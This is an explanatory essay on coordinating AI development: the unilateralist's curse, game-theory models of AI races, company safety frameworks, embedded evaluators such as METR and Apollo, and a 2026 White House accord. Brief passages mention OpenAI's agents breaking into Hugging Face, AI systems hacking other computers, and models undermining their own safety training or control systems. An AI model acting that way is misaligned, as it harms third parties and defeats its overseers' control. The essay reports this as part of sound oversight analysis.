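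Wellerstein finds that a single head of state appears to hold the authority to use nuclear weapons in practically every nuclear-armed country. Lewis and Tertrais add that many countries, though not the United States, give an important role to a civilian defence chief or the head of the military staff, but the details are often unclear.

The main argument for letting one person decide is speed. Supporters also worry that an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing one of the people who must approve it. To address this, Wellerstein suggests requiring several approvals in normal times and falling back on one person in circumstances set out in advance. Strong civilian control doesn't require a single decider, since two civilians could share the decision.

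The case for joint approval is strongest when the United States would be the first to use nuclear weapons, because there may be time to consult. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2019) proposes requiring the consent of other officials. The government already tracks everyone in the line of succession and can reach them at a moment's notice. Members of Congress introduced several bills to limit or discourage first use in 2025. The question became more pressing during the war in Iran. *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) warned that the president's psychology increased the danger of an unwise nuclear strike.

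The argument from speed is much weaker for most decisions about AI. A company can usually take days or weeks to decide whether to train or release a model, which leaves time to ask several parties. But if an AI system is breaking into other computers, someone must be able to stop it at once. It makes sense to require several approvals to start something dangerous and only one to halt it. Some halts will be mistakes, but a short one usually does little harm, and a group can decide later whether to resume.

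### Ways to lift the curse, and the case for mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that parties able to act or block something alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The simplest first step is to share evidence and reasoning. This can fail because well-informed people still disagree, and sometimes because the information is dangerous to share, as with a recipe for a deadly virus.

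Another remedy requires no communication. Before acting, each party supposes that it is the only one in favour and judges the step on that basis. In the paper's model, where a step is as likely to be good as bad, a lone decider should act on any positive estimate of the step's value. With two possible deciders, the estimate should exceed 0.54 times the typical error, and with four it should exceed the full typical error. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations in practice. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more hopeful assessment.

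Failing that, parties can keep their own opinions but let the group decide. In the model, even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, because height is unrelated to optimism. A majority vote is better, since it in effect follows the middle estimate and ignores the extremes. It also reduces bias, provided the voters' biases are at least partly independent. As a precedent from biology, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause research that combined DNA from different sources, and the pause held until participants in the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

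It is less clear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act may leave out people who never developed the ability because they thought it too dangerous. In AI, a vote among frontier developers would exclude anyone who had decided not to build such models. They also raise the possibility of giving a vote to everyone affected, and ask whether a party that means to go ahead whatever the result should have one at all. Leaving the matter to national laws doesn't solve the problem, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest.

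The main objection is that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did harm. They add that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They accept that where people are already too deferential, more conformity would make things worse.

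Hornbein (2020), in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that acting alone does more good than harm. He observes that people often bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else, which is a reasonable warning about how companies might use the idea. If employees could speak out only with their colleagues' approval, warnings like the one Jacob Coxon gave on leaving Anthropic would be rarer. A rule for approving dangerous steps doesn't have to cover warnings about them, and would probably work worse if it did.

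Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a chemist who finds a promising but possibly harmful malaria drug should pass it on for testing, because many later stages exist to catch the dangers. He says the curse matters most where such checks are missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he considers future AI an example of all three.

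By this reasoning, the need for joint approval depends on what can still be done after a mistake. The US government could force Anthropic's Fable 5 offline because the model ran on computers that the company controlled. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, nobody can recall the copies later. The case for requiring several parties to approve is therefore much stronger for publishing weights, even if this blocks some releases that would have been safe.

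## When do rivals who fear a disaster slow down?

Frontier developers might hold back even without a rule of joint approval, because a catastrophe would hurt them too. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum that he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause as well. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why coordination should be so hard.

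### Two simple games

Much depends on what each side could gain by racing while the other holds back. The tables below use invented payoffs, with A's first and B's second. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same goes for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer 4. Even a reliable promise from B to hold back would not help, because A would still do better by racing.

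Changing one number turns this into a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, though either can catch a hare alone:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A side that races while its rival holds back now gets 3, which is less than the 4 it gets if both hold back. So A wants to hold back if B does, but still wants to race if B races. The game has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. In one, both hold back, and in the other, both race.

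With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A side with no idea what its rival will do should therefore race. Game theorists call racing "risk-dominant" for this reason, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) applies the label to a hunt with the same payoffs. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races as both kinds of game in 1978, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). He argued that states can end up arming against each other even when they all want peace.

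### Which game is the AI race?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, works out where one game turns into the other. Let W be the gain from being first to build a superintelligence that stays under control, D the loss from a catastrophe, and p the chance that the builder loses control. If nobody builds it, both sides get zero. A side that builds it alone can expect:

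(1 − p)W − pD

This is worse than joint restraint when p exceeds W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt when the risk exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, any risk above 1% is enough.

This formula does not include the harm from losing to a rival, because a side does not lose to its rival when both hold back or when it races alone. That harm still matters in the stag hunt, since a side that dreads losing will need more confidence that its rival will hold back before it does so itself.

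A commenter on the post doubts that leaders fear catastrophe so much more than they value winning. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may think that winning quickly would let him live almost for ever. If he values that as much as he fears catastrophe, the race stays a prisoner's dilemma until the risk of catastrophe passes 50%.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) also reject the prisoner's dilemma, and argue that a government's reasons for wanting to win a race are also reasons to fear one. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that countries tend to speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but countries may still race.

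A more serious challenge to the idea that fear slows a race comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), which models two rivals deciding when to launch an AI that might cause a catastrophe. The loss would fall equally on both, whoever launches first. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains that the loss therefore cancels out when a rival compares going first with coming second, so even an enormous loss does not delay the race. Tan uses the term "Suicide Region" for the conditions under which both sides race even though each can expect to lose by it.

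Competing companies can reason in the same way. If a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, the company may as well race and hope to win, as the political scientist Wioletta Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

The disagreement is about whether one side's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely or only changes who causes it. Even a very frightened developer has little reason to hold back if he is sure that somebody else will take the dangerous step anyway, but he has a strong reason if his restraint would lead the others to hold back too. What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos fits a stag hunt, but it is weak evidence of one, since a chief executive who planned to exploit a rival's pause could say the same.

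### A race against safety research

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) gives the most detailed account of when companies would slow down without a government's help. In its model, two firms each choose a speed of development, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress.

A safety threshold also advances, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. It represents the state of alignment research or of society's readiness. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster strikes at a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate may rise as AI gets further ahead of the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

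Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. If the firms have capabilities A and B, the first one earns:

e^(αA − βB)

Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Pacing here means both advance at speed g and stay exactly on the safety threshold. If one firm has a lead, it may also have to wait for the other to catch up.

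Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as valuable to the firms as it is under the true, possibly rising one. They find three regions:

| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

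These results assume that firms respond only to their own current positions and that of the safety threshold. Firms can also respond to what a rival did in the past, for example by threatening to race forever if the rival ever breaks the agreed pace. In the lower two regions, such a threat does not help firms pace at a lower hazard than they could without it.

### The case of a flat hazard

The formulas are easiest to follow if the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. Let r be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which firms mark down future profits. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β a year, but the hazard adds to the discount. If both pace, profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), and there is no hazard. Measured in years of current profit, the two outcomes are worth:

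Racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

The firms do at least as well if they both pace as if they both race when the hazard λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). With the invented values α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, that threshold is 10% a year. This comparison does not predict what the firms will do. In the model, pacing also becomes an equilibrium at 10%, but racing remains one until the hazard reaches 25%.

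The gap between 10% and 25% arises because slowing down together costs a firm less than slowing down alone. For every year that a firm advances at speed g instead of speed 1, it ends up 1 − g units less capable, which lowers its later profits by a proportion of roughly (1 − g)α. If its rival slows down as well, the firm gets (1 − g)β of this back. A leading firm that slows down alone gets nothing back, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the danger is greater. A firm level with a racing rival would gain no safety by slowing down, because the risk depends on the more capable AI.

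The next table takes a discount rate of 25%. The model only works if the rate is higher than α − β, here 20%.

| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster within ten years if both race | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 15% | 78% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Both |
| 30% | 95% | 2.9 | 6.7 | Pacing only |

In this example, the firms would race even with a 39% chance of disaster within a decade, because they count human extinction only as an end to their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to slow down if they cared at all about the harm to others.

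Progress in safety research allows more capability without risk and reduces what firms give up by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, one cutoff falls from 10% to 4% and the other from 25% to 10%. If the hazard rises over time, a firm that cares more about the distant future is also more willing to pace, because a long race exposes it to the worst of the danger.

Delay, by contrast, makes rivals less willing to slow down. Suppose both firms have already raced past the safety threshold. To return to safety, they must pause and forgo growth while the hazard continues. With the figures above and a hazard of 15%, both would prefer to keep racing if safety needed more than about 15 months to catch up. Since g is 0.5, 15 months of racing is enough to put them in that position. An agreement that would have benefited both firms at the start may no longer do so a year and a half later.

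Firms that cooperate would not necessarily choose the safest course, either. When r + λ is less than α, as it is here at a hazard of 15%, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns developing at some risk, and both earn more than they would by pacing. Trust between developers could help them do this, which would leave everyone else worse off.

### Does it help to know how a rival is doing?

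In an older model, information can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

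Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already has a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, teams choose full safety.

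Once the teams know all the abilities, a close race tempts them to cut corners. The leader's safety level becomes its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a rival just behind takes hardly any precautions. The formulas in the report give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
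| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with cutting corners.

Fudenberg and Koh reach almost the opposite conclusion. They extend their model so that a firm deploys new capabilities after a fixed lag and can hide them until then. A firm that breaks the agreement can therefore race unseen during the lag, and it keeps its lead after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

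Between the two cutoffs, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough. With the same invented figures as before, their formula allows a lag of up to about 11 months if the hazard is 12%, and 2.4 years if it is 15%. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible however long the lag is. But when capabilities are hidden, mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every level of hazard, under the looser definition of equilibrium they use for this case. They suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could in effect shorten the lag by revealing progress before release.

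Most of the difference comes from two assumptions, about whether rivals can respond to each other and what they learn about each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once, so no team can respond to what another does. A team learns how able its rival is, and therefore how much it could gain by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep choosing and learn whether their rivals are keeping to the agreed pace. Each firm holds back partly because its rival would notice if it did not.

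The newer model fits present competition better, since developers release new models every few months and watch one another closely. If recursive self-improvement let one developer pull far ahead in a few weeks, rivals would have no time to respond, and the older model would fit better. An evaluator could reduce both dangers by reporting only whether a developer is keeping its promises, not how close it is to a breakthrough. That may be difficult in practice, because rivals could infer a good deal from a sudden breach.

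*Racing to Ruin* models firms that can never restart once they stop. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. If firms have little trust that their rivals are rational, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With more trust, there is also an equilibrium in which rational firms all stop immediately. With a great deal of trust, two rational firms will probably stop. If the odds that a rival is rational are twice what this requires, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most a quarter.

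Greater transparency can at first make rivals less likely to stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, but the danger is so great that even this may be enough for them to stop. If the unit of time is a year, the firms can agree to stop together when news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to reach the rival. They always race when it takes between roughly seven months and 2.3 years, and stopping becomes likely again when it takes less than seven months.

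Moderately fast news is harmful because a firm loses little by waiting. Each firm would rather see proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. When news travels faster still, a firm risks little by stopping first, because a rational rival will follow almost at once. This result depends on stops being permanent, and real developers can resume work after a pause. The result is still a reason to prefer frequent inspections to occasional ones.

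### Four strategic worlds

The models so far mostly treat the rivals as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states, one of which is ahead. Each state either races towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI safe. The outcome depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the gain from a safe win, how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner takes from the loser, and how uncertain the technology is.

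They describe four "worlds". In "preemption", both states race because each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe. "Trust" is a stag hunt, in which each will pause if it expects the other to. In "safe harmony", the danger is so great that both pause even without assurance that the other will. "Subversion" can occur only when one state is ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and does not want to risk a catastrophe, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of winning.

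The next table applies their formulas to a case where the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable. In the right-hand column, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike.

| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the gain from winning | States level | One state ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Preemption | Preemption |
| 3 times | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 times | Trust | Safe harmony |
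| 10 times | Safe harmony | Safe harmony |

A lead can therefore help or harm. If a catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning is good, a clear lead removes the need for trust. If it would be only three times as bad, a clear lead prevents a pause that equal rivals could have agreed on. Staying well ahead of a rival is safer only if the rival also thinks the catastrophe would be bad enough compared with winning.

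A smaller gap between winning and losing makes a pause easier. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, equal rivals could agree to pause once the catastrophe was 0.8 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 1.6 times. Without assurances, they would pause once it was 5.9 times as bad, instead of 8.9 times.

In this model, even if both states pause, one of them still wins the race and gets a perfectly safe superintelligence, so a "pause" here is more attractive than a ban that delayed the benefits for decades. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and the safety institutes that followed. These steps are evidence of concern, but they do not show whether any government thinks a catastrophe would be three or five times as bad as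 winning is good.

### More players, disagreement and other motives

Most of these models have two players, but there are more than two frontier developers. Suppose the stag hunt payoffs above apply to a group, and one developer racing is enough to remove the benefit of the others holding back. A developer with one rival needs to be only two-thirds sure that the rival will hold back, so if it is 90% sure, it should hold back too. With four such rivals, each deciding independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. This is just below two-thirds, so the developer should race.

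Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the same resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed and a smaller share into safety. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching powerful AI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but when there are few competitors it may also make the AI safer, because each firm has more to spend on precautions. In that case, a limit on computing power could increase the risk.

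Some findings are more encouraging for larger groups. According to the University of Chicago's account of the research, a firm that convincingly commits itself to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. In *Racing to Ruin*, if everyone can immediately see when a firm stops for good, no firm goes past the point where it would stop if its rivals stood still, however many firms there are.

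Disagreement about the risk is harder to deal with. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same view of it, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, which real developers do not. In the flat-hazard example, suppose one firm believes the hazard is 15% and the other believes it is 5%. The second firm would expect to gain by racing, so it would break any agreement to pace, even though the first firm's estimate is more accurate. As with the unilateralist's curse, the outcome depends on the least worried developer.

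Rivals may also disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles. Suppose two states are level and both think a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning is good. If they know they are level, they can agree to pause, but if each believes it is well behind, both will race. In this case, better information about a rival's ability would make the world safer, contrary to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

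Leaders also want things other than profit. At a hazard of 5%, profit-maximising firms always race, but a leader might see the disaster as an extra loss, beyond the end of the company, worth K years of current profit. With a discount rate of 25%, the expected present value of that loss is K × 0.05/(0.25 + 0.05), or K/6. Before subtracting this loss, joint racing is worth 10 and joint pacing 6.7, so this leader prefers joint pacing if K is more than 20. With the same firm, technology and risk, a leader who cares only about the company prefers joint racing.

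Political leaders have other motives. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president must think about elections every four years, which may reward decisions that harm the country in the long run. Rendall and colleagues report that Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president who believes this will see more to gain from racing, whether or not it is true. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that treats a race as inevitable might help to start one.

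### Where expectations decide

Between the two cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm does best to pace if it expects the other to pace and to race if it expects the other to race, so the technology and the profits do not determine the outcome. At a hazard of 15% in the example above, the same two firms could pace with no risk of disaster, or race with a 78% chance of one within ten years. Below the lower cutoff, the danger can be very great, but only one outcome is possible for profit-maximising firms, so it depends less on chance.

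In the middle region, small events can have large effects because they change what people expect. A leaked model might convince a rival that a developer has been cheating. A new chief executive with a reputation for recklessness might frighten competitors into racing, even before the executive has done anything reckless. The chief executives' calls for a slower pace in September 2026 bound nobody and did not change the profits from racing, but they may have made it more reasonable for each company to expect restraint from the others.

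Promises give rivals only limited reassurance. In the stag hunt above, a side that intends to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if its rival races, so it has a reason to promise restraint even if it doesn't mean it. Rivals should give more weight to a slowdown they can observe, or to the findings of an evaluator who would notice if a developer broke its word.

The width of the middle region also depends on the conditions of the race. It equals (1 − g)β, or 15 percentage points in the example. If developers competed less directly, one firm's progress would do less harm to the other's profits. If this lowered β from 0.3 to 0.2, the region would run from 15% to 25%, assuming a discount rate above 30%. At a hazard of 12%, the firms would then always race, because each would gain less from its rival's restraint, and they would no longer depend on luck. If β stayed at 0.3 and faster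 safety research raised g to 0.8, the region would run from 4% to 10%. At that 12% hazard, pacing would be an equilibrium and racing would not.

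## What can AI developers commit to, alone and together?

A promise to develop AI carefully restrains a company only if someone would notice a breach and the company would face consequences for it. Most promises by frontier developers don't meet both conditions. The weakest restrain only the executives who wrote them, and those executives can change the wording.

### Published safety frameworks

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published safety frameworks, which list in advance the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to use without stronger safeguards. A typical example is the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon.

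The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how companies check for such abilities. The least demanding method compares a new model with an older one that the company already considers safe, so any mistake about the older model carries over to the new one. If the new model is clearly more capable, testers can look for a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, whose lack experts think holds amateurs back. The most demanding method simulates part of an attack. Novices work through the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare how well the two groups do.

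The company chooses the thresholds and the tests, and then judges the results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how much discretion this gives the company. METR, which had seen a private version of Anthropic's August report, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If well-informed people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, the result depends on the judgment of the company applying it.

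Companies also change their commitments. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause if its models became too capable for its safety procedures. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the promise to do so regardless of what rivals did. Google has warned that its adoption of its own framework may depend on what others do. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that such a clause is conditional and transparent, as a good commitment should be, but that it only loosens safeguards.

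These clauses are defensible because a careful company that stops alone may leave AI development to less careful ones. But if every company is allowed to relax its commitments when a rival does, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them, much as the most optimistic party decides for everyone in the unilateralist's curse.

Outsiders usually learn that a company has broken its framework only if the company reports it. The company then risks only its reputation, apart from modest fines under some new state laws. A company that expects to break its framework can also revise it first.

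### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Amodei wants the evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

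By mid-October, six METR employees had company equipment, desks at Anthropic and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July. Anthropic thinks evaluators should be experts and own no shares in the company they assess.

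The first large result came on 5 November, from a METR team that had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

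METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR had the right to tell readers about these cuts and whether its findings depended on them.

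Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but they had based their review solely on the company's risk report, while the team with deeper access saw secrets that Anthropic wanted to protect. Better access therefore gives the public better-informed reviewers, whom readers must trust, but not necessarily better evidence.

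That may be enough for a rival deciding whether to slow down, since it mainly wants to know whether Anthropic is keeping its word.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations with separate tasks:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine their own safety training or the systems that control them, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
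- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

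Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

The limits on talking to staff are more worrying. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to speak to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI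 has refused to confirm something.

These rules would probably have mattered in the summer, when one OpenAI team's early warning signs did not reach the leaders in charge of incident response. An evaluator who could read internal messages and talk to anyone might have heard about them, while one who could speak only to approved employees might have learnt no more than the leaders did. OpenAI replied to NPR that the field has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

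SE Gyges makes a broader objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff and too many friends at Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the audit.

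Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. It cannot stop a model, and comparing it to a bank supervisor overstates its power, because a supervisor is backed by law. The charge that METR is too friendly with Anthropic is harder to assess. METR has published a doubt about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold and has told readers that the best evidence is missing. An evaluator under Anthropic's control might have avoided both disclosures. Anthropic could end the arrangement, but the public would notice and rivals would draw their own conclusions.

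Embedded evaluation therefore gives outside evaluators much more access to information than power over decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that it may achieve little if the findings have little influence on actual decisions. The findings can still have influence outside the company. NPR reports that METR's November findings led to calls for new regulation of AI systems that build their own successors.

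### A statement, a forum and an accord

The leading developers have also acted together, but so far without binding themselves. In July 2026 about 1,200 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated research might push AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text.

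The signatories didn't promise to do anything, so they can't break the statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, thought its value was in creating common knowledge, meaning that people know something and also know that the others know it. Common knowledge can matter in a race where each side would slow down if it expected the others to. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

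The employees who signed in July may have more power than they used. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff brought back a dismissed chief executive by threatening to leave. The July signatories made no such threat, but if researchers threatened to leave any company that broke an agreed pace, executives would have to take the threat seriously.

Developers can also share information, which requires a little more of them. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 they agreed to share information about three kinds of danger (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*): flaws in models, such as tricks that get round their safeguards; attempts to steal or tamper with models; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in hacking or making weapons.

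According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have exchanged collections of such tricks and details of their safety procedures, and used them to improve their systems. This probably lowers the risk with little downside, since a flaw in one company's model often exists in another's. But sharing is voluntary, so a company can keep a discovery to itself, and the other members may never find out. The three categories also don't cover how fast each company is moving or what it plans to do next, which is what a worried rival most wants to know. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has since called for clearer legal protections to encourage companies to share more.

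The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, goes furthest on paper. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to set up four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

| Layer | Who does the work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
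| 1 | The teams building and running models | Monitor abilities and alignment, and prevent models from hacking other systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the faults |
| 3 | An outside auditor or evaluator | Checks the controls independently |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receives all the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them |

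The White House set deadlines on 3 December, Reuters reported. The companies must form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. This sequence is awkward because the companies must choose their auditors a month before the deadline for settling what the auditors should check.

The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as already a success. The board committee will hear of a bad audit, but the public may not, and a founder with Mark Zuckerberg's voting power could replace the committee's members.

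The accord could still improve safety. A second team and an outside auditor might well have stopped the OpenAI tests in June, when the decision rested on one on-call employee's advice. But a company could also use a weak common standard like the accord as cover for retreating from a stronger promise of its own. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November programme as a way of meeting the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise of September.

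### Do companies keep their voluntary promises?

Earlier promises give some idea of what to expect from new ones. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including outside testing and protection of their models' weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

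These scores measure what companies disclose rather than what they do, and a company has good reasons not to publish details of its security, so the real record on securing model weights may be better than 17%. But nobody outside the companies could tell, which is a serious fault in a promise meant to reassure the public.

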